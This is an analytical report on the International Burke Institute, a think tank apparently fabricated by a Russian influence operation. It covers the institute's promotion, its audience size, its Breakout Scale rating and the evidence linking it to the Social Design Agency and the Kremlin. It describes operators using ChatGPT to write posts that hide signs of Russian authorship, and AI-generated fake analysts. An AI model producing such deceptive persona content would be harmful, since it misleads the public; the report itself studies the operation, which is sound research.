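On 17 November 2026, twelve weeks after OpenAI's report, JNS still had Avraham's article online without a correction or an editor's note. It is unclear whether Foreign Policy Blogs has added anything to its articles since the exposure.

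Deleting the articles may not be the best answer, because they are opinion pieces, much of their content about Greece or Albania doesn't depend on IBI, and removing them would make it harder to trace how the index spread. Publishers could add a short note explaining that OpenAI and Meta had linked the institute to a Russian influence operation, that IBI denied it, and that the author had described working with IBI. JNS would also have to send its note to the *Exponent* and any other newspaper that had republished the article, because correcting its own website wouldn't change their copies.

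## How was the institute promoted, and how many people did it reach?

IBI's promoters used AI to write social media posts that linked to its website and to invent analysts who argued its case. Their Facebook and Instagram accounts had very few followers. The operation's Telegram channels had thousands of followers each, but they posted about IBI only occasionally.

### What AI produced

The users OpenAI banned mostly asked ChatGPT for short posts that recommended articles on IBI's site and showed no sign of a Russian author. They also asked for the Substack replies, the logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and the German posts for Lahme Ente, which called for better relations with Russia.

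The channels covered five countries, so the repeated requests for Russian summaries of them may have been for the benefit of a manager who couldn't read all the languages. The requests were unrelated to publicity, and OpenAI doesn't say who received the summaries.

The invented analysts, journalists and former officials on Instagram were also made with AI, though not necessarily with ChatGPT. Meta doesn't name the tools used to make their portraits and videos, and OpenAI doesn't mention portraits or videos in its account of its users' requests. A generated face is harder to expose than a stolen photograph because an image search won't lead to the photograph's real owner. A video of the same face talking makes the person even more convincing, and until recently it would have required an actor.

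The IBI network's use of AI isn't unusual. Meta found generative AI in every network of this kind that it described in August, though some used it for little more than profile pictures.

The quality of the English varied. A Telegram channel called American Observer, which posed as an American news outlet, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy" in its description. One of the banned users had asked ChatGPT for the channel's profile picture, but OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the description. Jessica Brandt writes in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the operators promoted IBI without the language mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. That may be true of the posts ChatGPT wrote, but it is clearly not true of American Observer or the website's "Svetofor coalition".

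### How the posts led to the website

Accounts with IBI's name and logo promoted new articles as any organisation's accounts would, with a few sentences and a link. These posts reached people who already followed the institute, and there were few of them.

Other accounts seemed to belong to ordinary people who had come across an IBI article and liked it, but they posted little except IBI articles. They also had no obvious way to attract followers.

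The Substack replies avoided that problem by appearing under other people's posts, which already had an audience. Anyone who accepted the invitation to follow IBI would see its articles later. The method is slow because somebody has to find a suitable post each time, but with ChatGPT, writing the reply took almost no effort.

On Telegram, the operators could show IBI's work to people who had subscribed for partisan commentary. These readers probably agreed with much of the commentary already, so an IBI report would have looked to them like expert support for their opinions. OpenAI doesn't say which of the dozen channels shared IBI's material, so Lahme Ente may never have mentioned the institute.

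Meta doesn't say how often the Instagram characters linked to IBI, but it says the network portrayed European governments as lacking true sovereignty and cited the index in support. Someone who heard this claim from an "analyst" and then found a ranking that supported it could have mistaken them for two separate sources.

### Followers and advertising

Meta published the only exact figures. About 200 accounts followed at least one of the network's nine Facebook Pages, and about 200 followed at least one of its eight Instagram accounts. The number of people may be smaller than the number of accounts, because some people use both platforms and Meta doesn't say whether it left out the network's own fake accounts.

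The operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta's report of August 2026 allows a comparison with other networks that it removed:

| Network's origin and targets | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (IBI); Western countries, mainly France | 24 | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 |
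| Russia; Hungary | 10 | 15,200 on Facebook | $1,400 |
| Russia; Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | 64,600 on Facebook | $27,600 |
| France and Spain; France and Africa | 38 | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |

If the advertisements for IBI were meant to attract followers, they failed badly. Its promoters spent at least $16 for each follower, compared with about 9 cents for the network aimed at Hungary and about 11 cents for the one run from France and Spain.

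The advertisements may have had another purpose, such as sending people to IBI's website. An advertisement can reach far more people than follow the account behind it. If a thousand views cost $10, for example, $6,400 would pay for 640,000 views. Meta doesn't say how often it showed the advertisements or how many people clicked on them, so the 400 followers may not have been the network's whole audience, even on Meta's platforms.

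Facebook and Instagram may also have been a small part of the plan. According to VSquare, the budget in leaked documents about a proposed think tank in Israel was about $80,000 for the first six months, plus about 3 million roubles a month (roughly $30,000 at the late-2024 exchange rate) for content, accommodation and work with opinion leaders. If IBI grew out of that proposal and the money was spent as planned, the Meta advertisements cost less than 3% of the six-month budget. The institute could easily have gained more from one opinion leader with a newspaper column than from 400 followers.

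The Telegram channels were much more popular. OpenAI says they generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Lahme Ente had about 20,000, according to a Der Spiegel report cited by Ynetnews, which also gave two of the channel's recent headlines, "What Is NATO Hiding From Us?" and "Europe's Inevitable Downfall."

Twelve channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total. But this total counts people once for each channel they follow, and it includes any fake accounts. It is also a poor measure of how many people IBI reached. If a channel with 15,000 followers shared an IBI article, a fifth of them saw the post, and 1% of those clicked on the link, the website would get 30 visitors. These percentages are invented, but realistic ones would also produce a number far below 15,000.

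Telegram displays a view count under each post in a channel, so anyone could add up the views of the posts that mentioned IBI, but OpenAI published no such total. It says only that typical social media posts got "low numbers of views" and that IBI's official accounts had few subscribers. Neither company gives the number of visits to IBI's website, which would be the most direct measure of whether the promotion worked.

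### The Breakout Scale

Follower counts are hard to compare when an operation uses half a dozen platforms. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes a different measure. Investigators first identify where an operation planted its message, then look for "breakout moments", when people outside the operation carry the message to a new audience. They assign the operation a higher category the further its message spreads.

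| Category | How far the message gets | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform. | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours. |
| Two | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading. | A pro-Chinese network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted. |
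| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms. | The QAnon conspiracy theory did this before mainstream media reported on it. |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up. | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup that an Iranian operation had planted. |
| Five | A celebrity or prominent politician repeats it. | Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google and Hillary Clinton that a Russian state outlet had promoted. |
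| Six | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or it calls for violence. | Senior Democratic Party officials resigned after Russian hackers obtained the party's emails. |

OpenAI put the IBI operation at the lower end of Category Three because it had used multiple platforms and there were "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". The rating applies only to a particular time, since an operation can move up or down the scale.

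### Does Category Three fit?

The operation was active on at least eight platforms, which confirms the first part of OpenAI's reasoning. The second part is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't list the indications of breakout. It was probably referring to the Telegram followers, but under Nimmo's definition a breakout requires somebody outside the operation to pass the message on, and following a channel doesn't do that.

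The rating therefore depends on what counts as the operation. If it includes all the Telegram channels, and some of their readers forwarded the posts, a low Category Three rating is reasonable. If it includes only the promotion of IBI, the evidence OpenAI published fits Category Two better, because the posts appeared on many platforms but few people saw them, and the accounts that shared them were probably fake.

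A higher rating, Category Four, could also fit, because Šlerka writes that the index reached reputable media. But Nimmo requires the material to appear in a traditional outlet's main form of publication, such as a newspaper article or a television broadcast, and to get there through people outside the operation. Most of the known articles about the index were online commentary by a writer who had worked with IBI. The Philadelphia newspaper's reprint of one of them comes closest to meeting the rule.

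The exposure also complicates the rating. Nimmo counts hostile coverage as a breakout too, because it can introduce an operation to people who had never heard of it. Le Monde, Der Spiegel and others wrote about IBI in August, and their readers must greatly outnumber its 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram. Read literally, the scale would put IBI in Category Four from 25 August because of the OpenAI report that placed it in Category Three. But the higher category would be a poor measure of success for an institute that depended on people thinking it was real. OpenAI's rating makes most sense as a description of IBI's reach before the report came out.

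The campaign does not appear to have reached Category Five or Six. VSquare reports that the think tank's founder promoted its interests among members of Israel's parliament, but lobbying politicians does not mean that they repeated the message. Neither OpenAI nor Meta mentions a politician who endorsed the index or a government that acted on it.

Even a perfectly accurate rating would not show whether IBI changed anyone's mind. Nimmo says the scale estimates potential impact, and that a message can reach a policymaker who then rejects it. The traditional way to measure persuasion is to poll the audience before, during and after a campaign, but a national poll could not detect the effect of an operation this small. If all 20,000 of Lahme Ente's followers were German and it had converted every one of them, opinion among Germany's roughly 84 million people would have shifted by about 0.02 percentage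 points. A normal poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Success is also hard to judge without knowing the goal. Nimmo gives the example of two opposing rallies that Russian operators secretly organised in Houston in 2016. The rallies drew fewer than a dozen protesters on one side and an estimated 60 on the other, and nobody was hurt.

This is a particular problem with IBI, because a fake think tank may not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that Nimmo's scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. It proposes also looking at how embedded operators are in a community, at conversations between people and AI, and at what AI models have absorbed. If IBI wanted a few journalists and officials to cite it, the number of people who saw its LinkedIn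 posts was the wrong test. Nimmo's scale would still count a newspaper citation, but it could easily miss an official's use of a Burke score in a private briefing.

### Small audience, reusable institute

OpenAI argues that the operation mattered because its operators had built a believable institution, with experts, papers and an index. The posts directed readers to it, and the operators could have promoted it on a larger scale later. OpenAI had not previously disrupted a Russian operation this elaborate. Brandt agrees, calling the reach "modest" but the infrastructure notable. She sees the case as a sign that influence campaigns have matured over the past decade.

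The argument has some merit because a social media account loses most of its value when a platform deletes it, whereas a website keeps its articles and its ranking. IBI's site was still publishing after both companies had acted. It also survived the October hack, and CRC considers the disruption to IBI a limited achievement because the site and the Telegram channel came back quickly.

But almost any unsuccessful operation can be described as preparation for a bigger one. IBI's site had published for most of a year before OpenAI exposed it, long enough to attract more than a few hundred followers if people had been interested. Its main asset was its reputation, which a working website can't restore, because any editor who searches for IBI now will find the accusations within seconds.

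The papers also took little effort to produce, since most of those that OpenAI checked were copies. This makes IBI itself less valuable but the method more worrying, because the same people could set up another institute under a new name. Meta writes that disruption "displaces threats" and rarely ends them. Its main example is Doppelgänger, which split into several smaller campaigns after years of removals. OpenAI and Brandt's warning about fake institutes in general is therefore better supported than their suggestion that this one had a future.

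AI's contribution is easy to overstate. Brandt writes that AI helps operators produce targeted content at scale and makes them harder to identify, "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such campaigns. The IBI case supports the claim about speed, since a few people could post in several languages and run a cast of invented analysts. It doesn't show much scale, because OpenAI describes the ChatGPT output as "isolated promotional posts". AI also helped investigators identify the operators. OpenAI points out that it discovered the operation because the users had asked its product for help. Operators who run a free model on their own computers leave OpenAI no such records, so its reports will tend to feature less careful operators.

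Both companies were describing operations they had stopped, and each had reasons to welcome evidence of a small audience and an elaborate plot. A small audience suggests that they acted in time and that their products did little harm, and an elaborate plot makes the discovery more impressive. The scale isn't entirely independent either, because Nimmo, who designed it, later worked for Meta and then for OpenAI, although its criteria are public and anyone can apply them. Brandt doesn't work for either company, but her account of the reach relies on OpenAI's, and IBI had falsely listed some of her colleagues as its experts.

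The figures may still be right. Meta's are precise, and a company would be unlikely to invent a total as low as 200. OpenAI's are much vaguer. Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies already do, so that researchers and journalists have leads to follow. Such reports would be more useful if they included numbers. OpenAI had found the IBI posts on five platforms, and view counts for even twenty of those posts would have let readers judge what "low" meant.

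## Who ran it?

Journalists often call the promotion of IBI a "Russian influence operation". The phrase can mean that people in Russia did the work, that a Russian firm organised it or that the Russian government ordered it, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. The people who promoted the institute may not have run its website.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
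|---|---|---|
| People in Russia promoted IBI | OpenAI's and Meta's records of the accounts | Strong |
| The same people ran IBI's website | ChatGPT's text on IBI's own accounts, and Meta's findings | Strong for a close connection, moderate for control |
| The Social Design Agency (SDA) was responsible | Its plan for a similar institute, two months before IBI's domain existed | Suggestive |
| The Russian government ordered it | An official received that plan, and IBI's founders reportedly had a contact who worked for the Kremlin | Suggestive |

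Neither OpenAI nor Meta named a firm or a government body. The case against the SDA and the Kremlin comes from journalists, leaked files and the research group CRC.

### Were the promoters in Russia?

OpenAI was more confident in some parts of its report than in others. It referred to accounts "originating in Russia" at the start and "ChatGPT users in Russia" at the end, but wrote "very likely" in the passage on the users' identity.

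The clues OpenAI published would not be enough by themselves. Millions of people outside Russia write in Russian, including many in Israel. The VPNs are slightly stronger evidence, because somebody in Tel Aviv would not have needed one to use ChatGPT, but a careful operator might use a VPN anywhere. OpenAI probably also relied on account details that it kept private, such as phone numbers, payments or a login made without the VPN.

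The Russian trail was probably not faked by somebody elsewhere, because people who fake a trail want others to find it. These users had ChatGPT remove the signs of Russian from everything the public would see, and only OpenAI could read their instructions.

Meta found "links to actors in Russia" and said the network originated there. It doesn't seem to say this about every network with a Russian customer. In the same report, it said another network originated in France and Spain, although it thought the freelancers behind it were probably working for Russians. So Meta apparently believed that people in Russia did the work for IBI as well as benefiting from it.

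The advertising payments are less useful for identifying the operators. Some were in Guatemalan quetzales, and Meta doesn't explain why. The operators may have bought advertising accounts that someone else had set up in Guatemala.

Both companies name the organisations involved when they think they can identify them. Meta attributed other networks to the SDA and to ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI blocked accounts with links to Rybar, a pro-Russian media operation, according to Ynetnews. Neither company has said who employed IBI's promoters, which suggests that they didn't know or weren't sure enough to publish it.

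### Did they also run the website?

Meta called IBI a "fabricated think tank" and said the operators had created both it and the index. But Meta's records cover Facebook and Instagram, and it didn't explain how it knew who had made a website hosted elsewhere. OpenAI was more careful, and wrote only that the core of the operation "appeared to be" IBI. Brandt used the same verb in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

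The best public evidence of who ran IBI is the text that ChatGPT wrote for its official accounts. OpenAI found that the institute's own Substack account had posted some of this text in replies, so the banned users either controlled that account or sent their text to somebody who did. LinkedIn recommendations of IBI are weaker evidence, because an admirer in Russia could have posted them without asking anyone.

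This shows a close working connection, but not who was in charge. Many organisations pay an agency to write their posts, and an agency that can log in to a client's Substack page may have no access to the client's website.

The website's text also looks like the work of people other than the banned users. The banned users were careful to avoid signs of Russian, but whoever prepared the article on Germany left in a literal translation from a Slavic language. They could have been two teams in one organisation or separate organisations.

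Meta's findings are still hard to reconcile with an ordinary agency, which wouldn't normally invent former government employees to praise a client or plant papers by fictitious scholars on academic sites. The promoters and the people who ran the website most likely belonged to the same project. As Ynetnews noted, this doesn't conclusively prove that Moscow created and controlled the whole organisation.

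### IBI's denial

In its unsigned statement of 26 August, IBI objected, among other things, that Le Monde's article "implicitly links it to foreign information operations". IBI described itself as an institute that works in Israel and publishes original research.

In the passages The Jerusalem Post quoted, IBI doesn't explain why people writing in Russian used ChatGPT to produce posts for its accounts. There could be an innocent explanation, such as IBI hiring a marketing firm without asking where the firm's staff lived, but in that case IBI could have named the firm.

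IBI's statements are also less credible because UNICEF wasn't the only partner it had invented. The Insider found that IBI had listed the United Nations, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as partners. All of them told The Insider that they had never worked with it.

IBI could support its denial with documents. Israeli nonprofits have to report donations from foreign governments. According to CRC, the hackers who took over IBI's site brought up the rules on foreign funding in a mock reply to its complaint on 30 October. Accounts with no foreign donors would help IBI, but they wouldn't rule out cash, free work by people in Russia or money that came through a private donor.

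### The people in Israel

OpenAI declined to judge the role of the few real people in Israel who may have represented IBI. This was sensible, because OpenAI can see ChatGPT accounts but has no way of knowing what someone at a conference in Israel had been told about their employer.

IBI's representatives could have been partners who knew everything, contractors who didn't ask, or enthusiasts who believed in the institute. Russian planners have considered deceiving their own helpers before. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a plan to deface a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris. The planners required the perpetrators to be certain that they were working for a Ukrainian charity. Nothing public shows that anyone deceived IBI's representatives in this way, but the plan is a good reason not to assume that they knew who was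 behind the project.

According to Ynetnews, Der Spiegel reported that online evidence linked IBI to Dor Moriah, a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds. The charity has alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Neither Dor Moriah nor IBI answered Der Spiegel's request for comment.

This link is tentative, because Ynetnews doesn't say what the online evidence was. It could be anything from a shared board member to a joint event. The ties to the ministry are a separate allegation, and both allegations would have to be true to connect the ministry to the institute. The backgrounds of the charity's managers aren't grounds for suspicion either, since about a million Israelis come from the former Soviet Union.

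If both allegations are true, they point to a part of the Russian state other than the presidential administration, which the SDA works for. The two could have cooperated, but evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

VSquare and its partners went further than Der Spiegel. They reported that IBI's founders in Israel had close ties to a man whom the Estonian authorities suspect of spying for Russia, and that he had also acted as a front for the Russian administration. These ties are more specific than a web link between two organisations. However, the spying allegation is only a suspicion, and the ties don't show that the founders took orders from the Kremlin.

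The Insider also found links between IBI's leaders and other organisations that had spread pro-Russian messages. Britské listy's *Mapování infrastruktury ovlivňování spojené s Ruskem, která stojí za "Mezinárodním Burkeho institutem"* (2026) summarises CRC's own investigation, which described long-standing influence infrastructure. OpenAI had called the campaign new. Both can be right if the institute was new but the people and channels behind it in Israel were already established.

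### The Social Design Agency's plan

The case against the SDA begins with its leaked proposal, whose title means "Project for an NGO/institute/think tank in Israel". The file's metadata date it to 28 December 2024. According to Šlerka, the SDA's staff thought Israel was the best place for such a centre and wanted the founders to be Israeli citizens with political science degrees. Somebody registered IBI's domain on 22 February 2025, eight weeks after the date in the file's metadata.

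Whoever registered the domain is unlikely to have read about the plan and copied it. VSquare writes that an anonymous hacker published documents from the SDA in May 2025, almost three months after the registration. The registrant probably either saw the plan privately or had the same idea independently.

Somebody may have registered the domain while waiting for the money. Registration takes minutes, and the domain led only to a placeholder page until July. This could explain the gap of only eight weeks, which would be short for a firm that needed an official's approval and a budget.

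The document is much better evidence of what the SDA wanted than of what IBI was. It presumably doesn't contain the name Burke or IBI's web address, since Šlerka wrote that there was no proof that the SDA ran the institute. Šlerka concluded only that people who spread disinformation professionally were interested in a fake think tank of this kind.

The plan could also have reached IBI's makers without the SDA's involvement. In the chats that VSquare described, somebody sent the proposal to a Russian official, who could have liked it and hired somebody else. There is some precedent for sharing suppliers, as Meta found that Doppelgänger and a network run by ANO Dialog had outsourced work to the same contractor.

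Investigators differ in how confidently they describe the connection. VSquare wrote that its Czech partner had linked IBI to the SDA, a stronger claim than Šlerka had made for that partner two weeks earlier. CRC calls IBI "SDA-linked", and The Insider includes IBI's creation among the activities of a Kremlin-linked operation. Several of the investigations use the same leaked files, so they may not be independent evidence.

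The hackers said outright that the SDA had built the institute so that Western media would cite it. They may know more than they have published, since they run a website whose address once belonged to Doppelgänger and say they took it from the SDA. But the title of their parody's archive imitates the leaked proposal, so they may just have read the same document as everyone else.

Lyndell and Aronov found that the SDA had been trying to influence Israeli opinion since at least early 2023. Its campaign copied the design of Walla, a popular Israeli news site, and put the copies at a web address a few letters different from the real one. The SDA's managers wanted mainstream Israeli media to be discussing possible replacements for Volodymyr Zelensky within two months. That campaign was aimed at Israelis, whereas IBI wrote mostly for Western readers and gave Israel as its address.

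Meta lists IBI separately from the networks it attributes to the SDA. One of those networks had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, and promoted fake local news sites such as Pulse Media UA. Its advertisements sent people through chains of redirects and worked only in chosen countries, as Doppelgänger's had in 2023 and 2024. Meta reports neither technique for IBI. The separate listing is slight evidence that the SDA did not run IBI, but Meta learned of IBI through OpenAI's tip and published only a short account, so it may not have finished investigating.

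### The World Center for Strategic Studies

A later SDA file more plausibly describes a real website, though a different one. Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian businessman who opposes the Kremlin, has a blog that published an English translation as *Projects 2026*. The file lists eight projects for 2026, and the first is a think tank with separate sites planned in English, German, French and Spanish. Each site would publish 50 summaries or reworked versions of reports by respected think tanks every month, plus six original articles and two original reports.

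That makes 58 texts per site and 232 in total, although the SDA gave the total as 230. The targets also included 500 images and 300 social media posts a month. When the file was written, the English site was already online and its makers were still working on hiding who ran it.

According to Laine and colleagues, the leak includes a screenshot of a site called the World Center for Strategic Studies. Someone registered the site on 30 March 2026, about half a year after IBI began publishing.

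| | SDA's 2024 proposal | World Center for Strategic Studies | IBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | File created in December 2024 | Domain registered in March 2026 | Domain registered in February 2025 |
| Location | Israel | Not reported | Tel Aviv |
| People | Israeli founders with political science degrees | No named authors | Hundreds of listed experts |
| Material | Research to send to Western media | Analyses, planned mainly as reworked reports | Copied papers, country reports and an index |

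The two websites differ more than their descriptions suggest. The SDA wanted reports on "topics favorable to us" to be rewritten or summarised. IBI copied whole papers, including some of no use to Russia, and attached scholars' names to them. The World Center left out names, so it had no fake experts whom journalists could call.

The World Center's domain is five months older than OpenAI's report, so the center wasn't created to replace IBI after IBI was exposed. If the SDA ran both, it was building a second institute while the first was still operating. That would be odd for a small firm, but fairly normal for the SDA, whose plan already called for four nearly identical sites.

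None of the eight projects is an institute in Israel or a sovereignty index, which is weak evidence against the SDA having run IBI. But the list is clearly incomplete, since Doppelgänger isn't on it either. IBI might also be missing because other staff handled it or because somebody had already paid for it.

### Did the Russian government order it?

The SDA's ties to the Russian government are far better documented than its ties to IBI. In 2024 an FBI agent testified that the firm worked under the presidential administration's "direction and control". According to OSW (2024), a Polish research centre, American investigators had material showing that the Kremlin coordinated and paid for Doppelgänger's activities and set strict objectives for them.

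In the files that Laine and colleagues examined, the presidential administration acts as a client of the SDA, approving its work and expecting explanations when it goes wrong. In one chat, a user called Sofia wrote that she was waiting "for the go-ahead from SVK". A spreadsheet in the leak identifies her as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the administration whom the EU had sanctioned for her work with the SDA. The initials match those of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. In another message, Zakharova demanded to know why the SDA had kept notes of closed meetings.

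In one chat, apparently from around January 2025, Zakharova reported preliminary agreements with major Israeli media for a retired American general to publish "his" experts with them. She and her colleagues were still preparing a letter to the media from the general's organisation. The general told reporters that he had no formal relationship with any Russian entity. So within weeks of the proposal for a think tank, an official was discussing how to get chosen experts into the Israeli press. This fits the idea behind IBI, but the chat contains no mention of the institute.

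If the SDA ran IBI, it is therefore very likely that the presidential administration approved it. The government could also have ordered IBI from somebody else. To estimate the chance of state involvement, one has to add the two routes together:

P(state) = P(SDA) × P(state | SDA) + P(other) × P(state | other)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the SDA ran IBI, a 95% chance that the government ordered the work if the SDA ran it, and a 50% chance that the government ordered it if somebody else did. The overall chance that the government ordered it is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 73%. The inputs are invented, but they show that someone can reasonably be more confident that the government ordered the work than that the SDA ran it.

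An operation of this kind could also start without a government order. A Russian businessman might fund it to impress officials, or a small firm might build an institute first and look for a government client afterwards. IBI's modest advertising budget and tiny audience would fit either explanation. But the budget in the leaked proposal was also modest, so the amount of money is no guide to whether IBI was a state project or a private one.

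Even genuine leaked files need careful reading. Laine and colleagues point out that many of these files have no clear author, and that it isn't always obvious whether a document came from the SDA, the presidential administration or elsewhere. Neither the SDA nor the presidential administration responded to the reporters' requests for comment.

### Why similar methods prove little

Several groups with different sponsors have invented research institutes. Meta named ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm as the organisers of the Moldovan opinion surveys. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had been the first to draw attention to their invented institute, "vocepentru / rvm". IBI's methods fit ANO Dialog about as well as the SDA, so they are not enough to establish which of the two, if either, ran it.

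Meta also found invented opinion research pages in a separate Russian network. It suspected that some of the people behind that network had past ties to the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that closed in 2023.

The Strategic Culture Foundation, an online journal registered in Russia, is an older example with a different sponsor. It published Western writers with fringe views. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2021, saying that Russia's foreign intelligence service directed it. Like IBI, the foundation presented political argument as scholarship, but most of its writers were real people who had chosen to write for it.

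Fake institutes have also served countries other than Russia. The Hanover Institute served Israeli interests, and the network that attributed invented conference quotations to Canadian professors promoted Indian interests.

Operators can also copy each other. Technology companies, journalists and prosecutors publish detailed descriptions of how these campaigns work, which competitors can read. Staff change jobs, and freelancers work for more than one client. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) argues that the builders of Russia's propaganda machine deliberately made its parts replaceable. If so, a familiar method is weak evidence of who is using it.

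Meta distinguishes such resemblances from stronger evidence. It called the use of redirects by both Doppelgänger and ANO Dialog a tactical similarity, but treated their shared contractor as an operational overlap. Even with that overlap, Meta didn't treat them as one organisation.

Put as odds, the effect of a clue is

new odds = old odds × P(clue | SDA) / P(clue | another group)

Fake experts are common, so they are weak evidence that the SDA was responsible. If 60% of the SDA's institutes and 40% of other groups' institutes would have them, finding some multiplies the odds that it was the SDA by only 1.5. A plan for an institute in Israel is much rarer, so it is stronger evidence. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the SDA would start on its plan within two months, and a 1% chance that another group would happen to do the same thing. The odds would then rise thirtyfold. But if an official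 might have passed the plan to another contractor, the 1% could easily be 10%, and the odds would only triple. All these figures are guesses, but they show why the official who received the proposal matters so much.

### What would settle it

The leaked files include a good example of proof in another case, in which somebody left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. Laine and colleagues found that the leak contained an internal report on the attack, with photographs of the heads taken before they were delivered. The photographs had never been public, so whoever wrote the report must have got them from the people involved.

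Nobody has published anything comparable about IBI. Useful evidence would include:

- For control of the website: login records that match the connections OpenAI or Meta saw, or one payment method behind both the site and the advertisements.
- For the SDA: a contract, an invoice, or an administrator account belonging to one of its staff. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for the firm, so investigators have plenty of names to compare.
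- For the government: a message in which an official approves IBI's budget, asks for changes or receives a report on its results.

The SDA's staff liked to collect press coverage. After a campaign of vandalism against cars in Germany, a participant in one chat boasted that "Deutsche Welle is writing about us". If the SDA ran IBI, somebody may well have sent an official a report listing the articles that mentioned the index. Such a report wouldn't be proof, because the SDA is a contractor with a client to impress and could claim credit for a project that wasn't its own. A draft of the ranking from before its publication would be much stronger evidence.

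The leaked files cover the SDA's operations throughout 2025, when IBI was starting up, and don't mention a working IBI. But there are only several dozen of them, so the omission is weak evidence that the SDA wasn't involved.

The October hackers may have come closest to finding out who ran the website. An administrator account like theirs often shows the other users' names and email addresses, and sometimes when they last logged in. The hackers put their parody on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but CRC mentions no user list or login records. CRC also warns that hackers like these can disrupt a target before investigators have collected the evidence.
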